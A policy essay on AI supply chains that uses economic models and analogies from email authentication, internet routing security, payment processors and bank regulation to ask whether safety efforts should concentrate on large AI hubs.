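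Models come with less information as developers adapt them. In Laufer and colleagues' family trees of models, documentation shrank by half from parent to child, and about 30% of adapted models had model cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Restrictions on use can disappear as well. The licence for Google's Gemma models bans certain uses and requires anyone who passes on an adapted version to include the licence. Adapted versions that carry a different licence most often use one of two standard licences that contain no such bans.

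Applications rarely keep even a short legal notice from the models they use. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) traced 124,278 chains from a data set through a model to an application. When a model came with its full licence text and a copyright notice, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept the notice. Yet 74.2% of applications had complete licence documents of their own, so most of these developers evidently knew how to supply them.

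That audit covered permissive licences, whose notices contain no safety information, and developers may take more care with a warning about dangerous behaviour. But anyone can copy the few lines of a licence notice, while someone has to update a safety report whenever the model changes. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a company that finds an adapted model online and must choose whether to deploy, block or repair it, with incomplete information about how the supplier trained it.

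Information can also become less accurate as companies pass it on. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, studied how this affects explanations of automated decisions. Suppose one company's software rates job applicants and an employer's software turns the rating into a hiring score. An extra year of experience adds 2 points to the rating, and each rating point adds 3 to the hiring score, so the extra year adds 6 points to the hiring score. If each company overstates its own effect by 10%, the employer will tell applicants that the year adds 2.2 × 3.3 = 7.26 points, which is 21% too high. With a third company making the same 10% error, the overstatement would be 33%.

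Hopkins and colleagues prove a limit on how fast such errors can grow when they are random. In a chain of d companies, the average squared error in the final explanation is at most

C^(d−1) × (the first company's error) + (errors added along the way)

where C depends on how strongly each system responds to its inputs and how noisy the explanations are. If C is 2, a chain of four companies could multiply the first company's error by eight. If C is below 1, early errors fade.

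They also simulated the problem with small neural networks, in 50 trials of 100 cases each. Explanations became less accurate as chains grew longer or drew on more suppliers at each step. People who followed the passed-along explanation would also have had to change more to reverse a decision than people with an explanation of the whole system. The networks and data were artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real products. Still, a hub's safety report is probably more useful to its direct customers than to a firm several steps away, which receives only someone else's account of it.

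### Customers can undo a supplier's choice, sometimes at a cost

In another experiment, Hopkins and colleagues trained a supplier's model to be fair and then had simulated customers fine-tune it. The task was to tell water birds from land birds in photographs. Most water birds in the data appeared against water, which tempts a model to judge by the background. A fair model in this experiment treats the two backgrounds alike, for example by answering "water bird" equally often for each. Both supplier and customer trained their models to minimise

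error + α × unfairness

The researchers varied α, the weight on fairness, from 0 to 25.6 and trained over 10,000 models in all.

Customers could undo the fairness the supplier had built in, but the more weight the supplier had put on fairness, the worse the combinations of accuracy and fairness they could achieve. Customers who wanted the same kind of fairness as the supplier had no consistent advantage over those who wanted a different kind. The supplier's choice affected customers' options more than the customers' own choice of fairness measure did.

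The accompanying theory suggests why. For a simplified model, Hopkins and colleagues derive

(ε_v / ε_p) × C₁ ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ η_v × C₂

Here ε_p measures how much the supplier's model depends on the trait that the supplier wanted it to ignore, and ε_v measures the same for the customer's model. The customer wants its own model to ignore a second trait, and η_v measures how much it still depends on that one. The size of the customer's new weights is ‖r‖. Undoing the supplier's work raises ε_v, which requires larger weights, but meeting the customer's own goal keeps η_v low and the weights small. (C₁ and C₂ also depend on the models, so the formula shows the direction of the conflict better than its size.)

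The customers in the experiment retrained only the model's last layer, and retraining more of it might avoid the drop in performance. The studies of language models show little sign of a similar drop. In *SafeGene*, for example, the fine-tuned models averaged 90% accuracy on their new tasks even though attacks on them succeeded more often. If losing refusals doesn't worsen any result a customer measures, the customer has little reason to notice the loss or restore them.

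### When rules for customers make suppliers careless

Suppliers and customers may also adjust their efforts to each other. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general system and a specialist that adapts it for one use, such as medicine. The developer first brings safety to a level s₀. The specialist then raises it to s₁, and the two share the revenue, which grows with the final level of safety. With unit costs, their payoffs are

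Developer: δ × r × s₁ − s₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ) × r × s₁ − (s₁ − s₀)²

where r is the revenue from each unit of safety and δ is the developer's share. The squared terms are the costs of the two contributions.

Suppose revenue is 4 per unit of safety and the companies split it equally, so that each gets 2 per unit. The specialist moves last. If it adds x units, it gains 2x and pays x², so its best choice is x = 1. The developer expects the specialist to add one unit however much the developer invests, so it faces the same calculation and also invests 1. Final safety is 2, and each company earns 4 − 1 = 3.

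Now a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of at least 1.8. The product is already at 2, but the rule reduces its safety to 1.8 by letting the developer invest nothing. The specialist must then supply all 1.8 units itself, at a cost of 3.24, and it agrees because its revenue is 3.6. The developer also receives 3.6 and pays nothing, which is better than the 3 it earned before.

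With these numbers, any floor between 1.5 and 2 that applies only to the specialist reduces safety. If the floor is below 1.5, the developer would earn less than 3 by investing nothing, so it keeps investing.

Requiring the developer to invest at least 1 restores the original outcome, because the specialist again adds one unit. A minimum of about 0.78 would be enough. If the developer invested only the minimum, it would earn 3.6 minus the square of that minimum, which at 0.78 is slightly less than the 3 it earns by investing 1.

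| Floors | Developer invests | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Specialist 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Developer 1, specialist 1.8 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Developer 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Specialist 4 | 1.17 | 2.83 | 4 | 6.63 | 0 |
| Developer 2, specialist 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari prove that some weak floor on the specialist backfires however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets some. The range of harmful floors is wider when the developer's share is larger. In this example, it runs from 1.75 to 2 if the developer gets a quarter of the revenue, and from about 1.26 to 2 if it gets three quarters. This matters for hubs because a developer whose customers can't easily replace it can probably demand a large share.

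The last row of the table shows why they favour duties on both companies. Both companies earn more than they would without rules, and the product is twice as safe. Binding rules let each company rely on the other, which a simple promise would not. If the developer invested 2 and no rule bound the specialist, the specialist would add only 1 and earn 5, leaving the developer with 2. The developer would foresee this and invest less.

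A floor on only one company works less well. If only the specialist faces a floor, a strict enough one also raises safety to 4, but the developer contributes just enough to keep the specialist in business, and the specialist earns nothing. If only the developer faces a floor, setting it above about 2.73 would make the developer abandon the product, so final safety can't exceed 3.73.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari also give an example with one developer and three specialists in different markets, where companies can invest in performance as well as safety. Setting a minimum safety level for the specialists alone made the products less safe in two of the three markets. Setting one for the developer as well prevented this.

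### What the model leaves out

In this game, the specialist can add to the developer's safety but never reduce it, which conflicts with the fine-tuning studies. Suppose adaptation destroys half of what the developer contributed. In the example without rules, each unit the developer invests now earns it 1 instead of 2, so it invests only 0.5. Half of that survives, and final safety is 1.25. The product loses 0.5 directly and another 0.25 because the developer invests less.

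Poor inheritance also weakens one of the better arguments for hubs. A developer pays for safety work once, however many specialists use the model. With 20 specialists like the one in the example, it would invest 20 units instead of 1, because each unit earns revenue in 20 products. If only half of the safety work survived adaptation, the developer would invest 10 units, and 5 would reach each product. The hub would still do far more than a developer with one customer, but it would provide only a quarter of the benefit it would with full inheritance.

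The assumption that buyers pay for safety is also optimistic. They may pay for a medical assistant that gives fewer wrong answers, but probably not for one that refuses to help a stranger make a poison. If safety brings in no revenue, neither company in the game would invest in it without a rule, and a weak floor on the specialist couldn't reduce investment that was already zero.

Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, study a related chain, in which one provider sells fine-tuning and access to two competing firms. They ask what benefits consumers, and leave safety out. A product's quality is

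q = α + V

where α is the quality of the provider's model and V is the amount of data that the firm uses for fine-tuning. Policies that sharpen price competition between the firms reduce their profit from each sale, which gives them less reason to pay for fine-tuning. Consumers gain from such policies only when computing or data preparation is expensive. Subsidies for computing help consumers only when these costs are low. Policies that make firms compete on quality always help consumers, but they raise the provider's profit and reduce the firms'.

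Both papers show that a rule for the companies nearest the consumer can benefit their supplier. But Qian and colleagues treat the provider's base quality as fixed, so the provider can't respond by neglecting its own model, which causes the problem in the other game. They also assume that more fine-tuning always makes a product better. That may be true of a legal assistant's accuracy, but the safety measurements suggest that a policy could raise quality in this sense while weakening refusals.

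### Hosted services, downloaded models and finished products

How much protection a customer inherits depends largely on where the model runs. Qian and colleagues describe the hosted arrangement, in which the customer uploads its data, the provider fine-tunes the model and keeps it on its own machines, and the customer never receives the weights. With an open model, the customer downloads the weights and can run them anywhere.

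| Protection | Hosted by the supplier | Downloaded by the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | May weaken with fine-tuning, but the supplier can retest them | May weaken with fine-tuning, and the customer must retest them |
| Filters on requests and answers | The supplier can apply them to every customer | The customer must install and run them |
| Monitoring for misuse | The supplier can do it | The customer must do it |
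| Repair of a fault found later | The supplier can update the service | The customer must install the repair and may have to repeat its fine-tuning |
| Limits suited to a particular job | The product's maker must add them | The product's maker must add them |

Hosting alone doesn't preserve a model's refusals. Fraser and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on general, harmless data made OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo give more harmful answers. But with hosting, the supplier still has the altered model and can test it before the customer uses it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* recommends that suppliers of hosted fine-tuning offer tools for monitoring alignment and let customers examine versions saved during training, so that they can choose one from before alignment worsened.

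Changing an upstream model can also break products that depend on it or make them behave unexpectedly, as Hopkins and colleagues point out. A hub can therefore spread new faults as well as repairs, so customers need to repeat their own tests after a major update.

The supplier can't provide the protections in the last row of the table, because they depend on the job. A company using a language model to control a robot that helps patients has to decide which movements need a nurse's approval and how the robot should stop. The supplier may not know that the robot exists. Khan and colleagues conclude that developers should test the model again after adapting it, in the setting where people will use it, because tests of the original reveal too little about the adapted version.

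A hosted hub is therefore a better place to concentrate safety funding than a hub whose models people download. A funder can pay the hosted hub for filters and monitoring that cover all its customers' traffic. With an open model, the funder should probably reserve some money to test the adapted versions that other developers build on. In the IBM Granite family that Laufer and colleagues traced, this would mean testing just two models, although each of their descendants could still have lost some of its safety training.

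## Can hubs make others safer by setting terms of access?

Customers who adapt a model can weaken its safety training, but a supplier can make good conduct a condition of selling to them. Such a supplier doesn't need anyone to imitate it, because its customers comply to keep a service they want.

Suppose a firm earns V with the gatekeeper's service and A with the best alternative. Meeting the terms costs c, and the gatekeeper catches and cuts off a firm that breaks them with probability q. The firm does better to comply if

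c < q × (V − A)

If V is 100, A is 40 and c is 20, the gatekeeper has to catch more than one offender in three. If a rival supplier raises A to 85, a firm that leaves loses only 15. That is less than the 20 it would lose by complying, so it won't comply even if the gatekeeper catches every offender. A gatekeeper therefore has to be able to see what its customers do, be willing to refuse them access, and have few competitors.

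Hubs can more easily refuse access to customers who reject their terms, because losing one customer usually costs them only a small share of their sales. They lose this advantage if customers object together or if one customer provides half their revenue.

### Google's rules for bulk email

More than 2.5 billion people use Gmail. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts has had to prove since February 2024 that each message comes from the domain it names. These senders must also avoid sending unwanted mail and make it easy to unsubscribe. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time.

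Google enforced the rules gradually. HKCERT's *Google now blocks spoofed emails for better phishing protection* reports that senders first got temporary errors on a small portion of their messages, with codes that explained the problem. Google began rejecting messages in April 2024 and stepped up enforcement again in November 2025.

Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports Google's finding that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion in 2024. If both figures cover the same period, about 140 billion unauthenticated messages still arrived. Google also found that 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice. Red Sift's *Where are we now?* (2024) counted nearly 800,000 new DMARC records in the month after the rules began. A DMARC record states what receivers should do with mail that fails the checks. Just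 before the rules began, 91% of the world's domains had no such record.

These numbers come from Google and from companies that sell authentication, but the timing strongly suggests that the rules caused most of the change. An earlier, weaker requirement had already reduced unauthenticated mail by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*.

The effect on fraud is less clear, because criminals can authenticate mail from domains they own. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* reports that users saw 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier, but attributes the drop to Gmail's new security features in general.

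A government order can raise adoption even further among the organisations it covers. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a 2017 directive that required US federal agencies to adopt DMARC. The share of agencies that had adopted it rose from about 14% to over 91% in 18 months. Google's rules led to less complete adoption, but they reached senders in every country and didn't require a law.

Email is unusually well suited to gatekeeping because a server can check every message automatically, Google loses little by rejecting one, and a sender has no other way to reach a Gmail user's inbox. Few AI safety practices can be checked this easily. For example, a cloud company can't tell from a customer's payments whether the customer spent a month testing its model.

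### A simulation of secure Internet routing

The Internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks that announce to one another which addresses they can reach. A network can announce someone else's addresses, by mistake or on purpose, and attract traffic meant for those addresses. By 2011 engineers had designed protocols that check the whole route, but these work only if every network along the route uses them, so early adopters gain little.

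Gill, Schapira and Goldberg, in *Let the Market Drive Deployment* (2011), used simulations on a map of about 36,000 real networks to test whether a few early adopters could start the process anyway. Adopters still accepted insecure routes but preferred a secure one when two were otherwise equally good, which let carriers win traffic by becoming secure. A carrier adopted the protocol if it expected its customer traffic to grow by more than a threshold θ, which represented the cost of adoption. It then gave a lighter version to its customers that had no customers of their own. Such networks make up 85% of the total.

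With θ at 5%, ten early adopters led 85% of networks to adopt. These ten were the five best-connected carriers and five large content providers, such as Google and Facebook. In one case, two carriers competed to deliver Sprint's traffic to the same customer. One became secure and won the traffic, and the other followed three rounds later to win it back. Carriers that never adopted lost 13% of their traffic on average.

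When adoption was cheap, almost any set of early adopters worked. At thresholds of 10% or more, the choice became important, and the five best-connected carriers had far more influence than 200 networks chosen at random. The AI race model lacks this comparison between hubs and random placement. The five content providers, though also large companies, achieved about as little as having no early adopters, because they produce traffic and don't carry it for others.

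At a threshold of 50%, even the 200 best-connected carriers led only about half of all networks to become secure. About 96% of the secure networks were small customers whose carriers had given them the light version. Competition was driving almost no adoption, and most of the benefit came from hubs securing their customers' networks for them.

In *Do Not Complicate Routing Security with Voodoo Economics*, Bush (2011) objected that the simulation used a standard but unrealistic model of how carriers choose routes. Several of the largest carriers had for decades preferred routes through other large carriers, while the model assumes that carriers prefer routes through their own customers.

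*BGP Security in Partial Deployment* (2013) found that adoption can spread without stopping many attacks. Security improved little when more than 20% of networks, including the largest carriers, had adopted the protocols but still put cost or route length ahead of security. Most networks that kept a secure route during an attack would have reached the right destination anyway. Starting with the second tier of carriers worked better. In simulations of several defences, *Ain't How You Deploy* (2024) mostly found no advantage for any one placement, although protecting 19 networks at the top would cost far less than protecting nearly all of them.

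### What happened when the largest carriers refused bad routes

Carriers had still not deployed full route checking in 2023. They instead adopted a simpler check, in which the owner of a set of addresses registers which network may announce them. Carriers then reject any announcement that contradicts the register (an "invalid route").

*RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory, 2024) reports that by April 2024 all but one of the largest carriers rejected invalid routes. An invalid route spreads only a third to a half as far as it otherwise would. In January 2023, a Pakistani network accidentally announced some of the French company Orange's addresses. *Exploring the Latest RPKI ROV Adoption Numbers* (Madory and Snijders, 2023) reports that the bad route reached 25% of its observation points and would have reached all of them without the check. The figure could have been 1% if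 one more large carrier had rejected the route.

A few large carriers therefore protect many networks that do no checking themselves. *RScope* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured 21,827 networks and found that 2,942 were protected, but only 1,127 of those did their own checking. When Comcast started rejecting a test route, 94 networks lost access to it at the same time.

Most of this benefit is coverage, and the carriers put less pressure on others than Google did. They reject routes that contradict the register but accept routes to addresses that nobody has registered, so an owner who ignores the system keeps its service. Owners still have a reason to register, because carriers will then block impostors. The share of routes with a registration rose from about a third in 2022 to just over half in May 2024, and Madory calls the growth remarkably steady over four years. Adoption of email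 authentication, where senders faced rejection, jumped within weeks.

The carriers' checks on routes also have gaps. Li, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *RoVista*, found that some networks accept invalid routes from their own paying customers, since rejecting them could reduce profits. For about two years, the carrier Zayo rejected invalid routes only from other large carriers, and it accepted them from customers until April 2024. Networks can also bypass the large carriers by exchanging routes directly. Li, Li and Chung, in *ImpROV*, point out that a network that checks routes can still send traffic to the wrong place if a later network on the path doesn't check them. *Beyond the Next Hop* (2026) found that nearly all the networks it measured still forwarded some traffic to an invalid origin.

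An AI hub could be similarly tempted to exempt its highest-paying customers. A cloud company might apply its terms more strictly to start-ups than to a laboratory that rents a tenth of its chips.

### Who could be a gatekeeper for AI?

Several kinds of company control something that AI developers need, but those that can see the most often have many competitors.

| Gatekeeper | What it can see | Where a refused customer can go |
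|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | The buyer, but little of what happens later | Companies that rent out chips |
| Cloud company | The customer's identity, and how many chips it rents for how long | Other cloud companies |
| Provider of a hosted model | Requests and answers | Rival models, including open ones |
| Model marketplace | Uploaded files and their descriptions, but not use after download | Other sites and private archives |
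| App store | The app, but not later changes on the developer's server | The web |
| Payment company | Who gets paid, and how much | Other payment companies, or free distribution |

Cloud companies look most promising for large training runs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) examines three things they might do: verify customers' identities, add up the computing power each customer uses, and work out what kind of task it is running. If a developer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the total is about 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The cloud company can calculate this from its billing records. But the developer could split the work between two companies, and each would see only half. The total also doesn't show whether the chips were training a new model or answering users' questions with an existing one.

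In January 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify their foreign customers' identities, much as banks do. They would also have to tell the government when a foreign customer trains a large model that could help with cyberattacks, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*. The proposal did not cover American customers.

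It would also miss companies that train on their own chips, as Google does. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggests that large technology companies could keep the same records of their internal use. But a company that reports on itself is a weak gatekeeper, because it can't credibly threaten to cut off its own access.

Existing export controls show how customers can get around limits on access without breaking any rule. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but its export rules generally don't stop a data centre in another country from renting the same chips to Chinese companies. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* estimates that such rentals could raise China's access to computing power by at least 60% in 2026. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let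 the government restrict them, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The Senate had not voted on the bill by July 30, when Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) appeared.

A cloud company acting alone would have less leverage than Gmail. *AWS, Google, Oracle, Microsoft Top Gartner's Cloud AI Infrastructure List For 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes a ranking of 17 providers that includes Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. A firm that needs 50 chips could probably use any of them, but not all of them could supply 10,000 at short notice, so the largest developers have fewer alternatives.

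### Payment companies and models of real people

The best-documented case in AI is Civitai, a site where people share image models. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 items on the site and found that 15% were add-ons designed to reproduce a real person's likeness. Users made sexual images with many of these add-ons. At that time, people could ask Civitai to remove their likeness, but *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) notes that the site's rules did not explicitly ban models of identifiable people made without their consent.

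In May 2025, Civitai's card processor stopped processing its payments, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported. The same month, Civitai banned AI models of real people, which years of complaints and press coverage had not led it to do. It cited pressure from payment companies and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, so the ban can't be attributed to payment companies alone.

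Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, and its users organised to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, about a tenth of those deleted if Civitai removed close to 50,000. Uploaders had given them names such as "Test model", so anyone looking for a particular person had to use a separate website that matched the old names to the new files. The ban therefore made even the models that survived harder to find.

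Others may have survived elsewhere. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied sexual image models that users shared on the forum 4chan, nearly all of them through one archive. Of the models on the archive, 63% had disappeared from their original site at least once but were still available to download. The study could count only models that people were still sharing, so 63% is not the survival rate of deleted models. The finding suggests that sites should check models before publishing them, because deleting a model doesn't remove the copies users have already made.

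Some of Civitai's users moved to a similar site, Tensor.Art. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that Tensor.Art restricted the same kinds of content in July 2025, also because of payment companies. A payment company can press for restrictions on each commercial site that users move to, which Civitai could not do. But it has no such leverage over volunteers who share files for free.

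### When stricter terms make things worse

Stricter terms of access can increase total harm if they displace enough risky customers to companies with weaker safeguards. Suppose a cloud company has 100 risky customers who would each cause one unit of harm, and its monitoring prevents half of that harm, leaving 50 units. It then introduces stricter terms that prevent 80% of the harm from customers who stay. If 40 customers leave for a company with no monitoring, they cause 40 units of harm and the remaining 60 cause 12, for a total of 52, slightly more than before. With these numbers, the stricter terms reduce harm only if fewer than 37.5% of the risky customers leave.

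Banking offers a larger test of how customers respond when only the hubs face stricter rules. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators designated certain banks as globally important, partly because of their ties to other financial firms, and required them to fund themselves with more shareholders' money. This requirement, called a surcharge, is a cost to the hubs and not a condition they impose on customers. *GSIB surcharges and bank lending* (Favara, Ivanov and Rezende, 2021) found that American banks with higher surcharges lent less to companies than other banks did. The companies' total borrowing did not fall, because they switched to other banks.

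Riskier borrowers may find it harder to switch. *GSIB Status and Corporate Lending* (Degryse, Mariathasan and Tang, 2020) studied large shared loans in several countries and found that the designated banks cut lending mainly to risky companies. Those companies then grew more slowly than similar companies that borrowed elsewhere, which suggests they couldn't replace the credit. According to a Federal Reserve note, Degryse and colleagues attribute most of the cut to stricter supervision rather than the surcharge.

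If AI worked the same way, terms of access might be most effective against customers that other suppliers also don't want. But a lender loses money when a risky borrower fails to repay, whereas a cloud company gets its fee whether or not a customer's model later harms someone. The cloud company therefore has less reason to turn away a risky customer unless the law makes it liable.

Some borrowing also moves outside the regulated system. *The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) links tighter capital rules for American banks to the growth of lightly regulated lenders. Open models are the nearest equivalent in AI. A firm that loses access to a hosted model can download an open one and run it where the original supplier cannot see or block what it does. It is unclear how many refused customers do this, but open models are easy to obtain.

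As open models become more capable, a customer loses less by leaving a hosted one. In the inequality at the start of this section, A moves closer to V, so a hosted supplier can no longer enforce terms as strict. Large open models still need many chips, so cloud companies keep some leverage over the firms that run them, but they have almost none over someone running a small image model on a home computer.

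### Private companies with public power

Gatekeepers might shut out newcomers, and another objection is that nobody elected these companies to make rules for everyone else. 404 Media describes payment companies as the "ultimate arbiter" of what people can easily find online. Payment companies can also apply their rules inconsistently. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reports that Stripe refused to serve the adult industry while it processed payments for sites that produced sexual images of people without their consent.

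In internet routing, even a narrow and sensible rule can hurt the wrong people. Internet Society's *Demystifying RPKI-Invalid Prefixes* traces more than 96% of invalid address blocks to configuration errors, so carriers that reject them mostly punish honest mistakes. In January 2024 a hacker logged into Orange España's account with the leaked password "ripeadmin" and changed its registrations. Carriers then rejected the company's real routes, and one of those routes fell to less than 20% of its usual reach. The attack worked only because so many networks enforced the rule. Bush had asked in 2011 whether operators would want their routing to depend on the "whim" of the organisations that keep the register.

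One reply is that governments can write the rules and leave companies to apply them. The proposed checks on cloud customers work this way, and a refused customer could challenge the rule in court or vote against the people who made it. But a government may want something other than safety. The sponsors of the bill on renting chips mainly want to keep computing power from Chinese companies, so even a careful Chinese developer could lose access.

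Another reply is that a gatekeeper can apply its terms predictably. Google published its email requirements in advance and warned senders before rejecting their messages, and senders could check for themselves whether they complied. An AI supplier could do the same with a rule such as "verify your customers' identities". This would be much harder with a rule such as "develop responsibly", because the supplier would have to decide what counts as responsible, possibly in a dispute with a customer that is also its competitor. An independent appeals body would help, but the supplier would have to agree in advance to restore service if it lost an appeal.

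Refusing to set terms doesn't make a hub neutral either. A carrier that passes on a false route helps it spread, and a cloud company that rents chips to a reckless developer profits from the result. This argument is strongest for harms that are easy to recognise, such as a forged route or a sexual image of a real person made without consent. Experts still disagree about how much testing a laboratory's model needs, and a cloud company isn't especially qualified to settle that question.

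## What stays exposed when only the hubs are protected?

Even if every large AI company became as careful as its critics wanted, many smaller developers would still buy nothing from these companies, and others would have moved to careless suppliers to avoid their terms. The remaining danger from these smaller developers depends on how the efforts of separate firms combine into collective safety.

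### Total effort, best effort and the weakest link

Economists call something a public good if everyone can benefit from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to AI safety and warn that companies and countries may invest too little because they benefit from each other's precautions anyway.

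Economists traditionally measured a public good by adding up everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that sometimes only the largest contribution counts, and sometimes only the smallest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the difference with a walled city. If the wall's strength depends on the builders' combined work, the city's safety depends on total effort. If attackers can climb over the lowest point, safety depends on the weakest link. If there are several walls and only the highest one matters, safety depends on the best effort.

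Suppose four developers make safety efforts of 8, 3, 3 and 2, and a funder can pay for four more units.

| | Before | All four units to the leader | One unit to each | Lowest raised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efforts | 8, 3, 3, 2 | 12, 3, 3, 2 | 9, 4, 4, 3 | 8, 4, 4, 4 |
| Total effort | 16 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Best effort | 8 | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| Weakest link | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Giving all the money to the leading firm is the right choice if safety depends only on the best effort, but it achieves nothing if safety depends on the weakest firm. If safety depends on the total effort of all firms, it doesn't matter who gets the money unless some firms can produce more safety with the same amount.

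The benefit of safety research depends mostly on the best single effort. If one laboratory finds a reliable test for hidden dangerous abilities and publishes it, a hundred weaker attempts add little. Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions fall furthest short in this case, which is a good reason to pay someone to do the work. But Varian notes that the work should go to whoever can do it most cheaply, and that might be a university group with few links. A large laboratory might also fund the research without a grant if it gains enough from the result.

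When several companies hold copies of a model, it is only as safe from theft as the least secure copy. Deliberate misuse is similar, since a criminal can choose whichever model refuses least, but only among models capable enough to help. If five hub laboratories have the only models that can assist with a certain kind of attack, protecting those five is enough. Once a small developer releases an open model with the same ability, safeguards at the five will stop only people who don't look elsewhere. The case for concentrating on hubs is therefore strongest while a dangerous ability is new.

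Hirshleifer found that voluntary effort comes closer to the ideal level when everyone's safety depends on the weakest link. A firm that cuts its effort can't rely on the others to make up for it. But Varian shows that the firm with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for everyone. A small developer that would lose little if its copy of a model leaked could set that level close to zero. Adding firms makes this worse, because a larger group is more likely to include one with very high costs.

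Varian's model supports fining the firm that can reduce the risk most cheaply when safety depends on total effort, but it supports a standard of care that every firm must meet when safety depends on the weakest link. The European and American laws that put the heaviest duties on the largest developers fit the first case much better than the second.

### Accidents at 5 hubs and 95 small firms

Accidents are closer to a total-effort problem than a weakest-link problem, even though one firm's accident is enough to cause a disaster. In a true weakest-link problem, only improving the weakest firm helps, whereas any firm that lowers its own accident risk makes a disaster less likely.

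Suppose an industry has five hubs, each with a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year, and 95 small firms, each with a 0.1% chance. If accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.99^5 × 0.999^95)

or about 13.5%. If all five hubs halve their risk, the total falls to 11.3%. If all 95 small firms halve theirs, it falls to 9.3%. Per firm treated, the hubs return ten times as much, so a funder who can reach only five firms should choose them. Even so, perfectly safe hubs would leave a risk of about 9.1%, because the small firms together cause more accidents than the hubs do.

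The ranking of the two groups depends on the number of firms in each, multiplied by the risk per firm.

| Industry | No change | Hubs halve their risk | Small firms halve theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hubs at 1%, 95 small firms at 0.1% | 13.5% | 11.3% | 9.3% |
| The same, but hubs at 3% | 21.9% | 15.7% | 18.1% |
| The same, but only 30 small firms | 7.7% | 5.4% | 6.3% |
| The same, but 995 small firms | 64.9% | 64.0% | 42.2% |

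With the other values in the first row unchanged, halving the hubs' risk becomes the better choice if each hub's risk is above about 1.9% or if there are fewer than about 50 small firms.

The hubs' tenfold advantage per firm can disappear too. If halving the risk at a large laboratory costs more than ten times as much as at a start-up, the start-ups are better value. Some small firms may also be far more dangerous than the rest. If one of the 95 is a reckless developer with a 5% risk, halving its risk lowers the total by slightly more than halving the risk at all five hubs. A funder would have to find that developer first, and counting links wouldn't help with the search.

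This arithmetic leaves out two things that favour protecting the hubs. The first is that a failure at a company with hundreds of millions of users could do much more damage than one at a start-up. If an accident at a hub does more than 1.9 times as much harm as one elsewhere, halving the hubs' risk prevents more expected harm than halving everyone else's.

The other is influence. The calculation so far assumes that a careful hub makes no other firm safer. Suppose instead that the hubs halve their own risk, and their example, models or terms of access also reduce the risk at each small firm by a quarter. The total then falls to 9.2%, about the same as if all 95 small firms had halved their risk. A funder could get that result by working with five companies. But a quarter is a lot to expect from influence, because fine-tuning easily weakens inherited safeguards and other companies have copied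 little of the leaders' practice without a law requiring it.

### Harms that spread from one firm to another

Protecting hubs helps more against harms that spread along the network's links, such as a computer worm or a poisoned data set that one developer passes to another.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Immunization of complex networks*, studied this with a model of disease. An infected node can infect each of its neighbours, and after it recovers it can catch the disease again. The spreading rate, λ, is the rate at which an infection crosses a link divided by the rate of recovery. On a network with random links, the infection persists if

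λ > ⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩

where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of the squared numbers. Squaring gives hubs a great deal of weight, because a node with many links is both more likely to catch the infection and able to pass it to more neighbours.

If each hub among the same 100 firms has 40 links and each small firm has two, the average number of links is 3.9 and the average of the squared number of links is 83.8, so an infection persists at any spreading rate above about 0.05. If every firm had 3.9 links instead, the threshold would be about 0.26.

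Now let λ be 0.25. Protecting a random share g of the firms reduces the spreading rate to λ(1 − g), so a funder would have to protect more than 81 of the 100 to stop the infection. Protecting only the five hubs would also stop it. About half of the small firms' links lead to those hubs, and once the hubs are protected, each small firm has on average only about one link left that can carry the infection.

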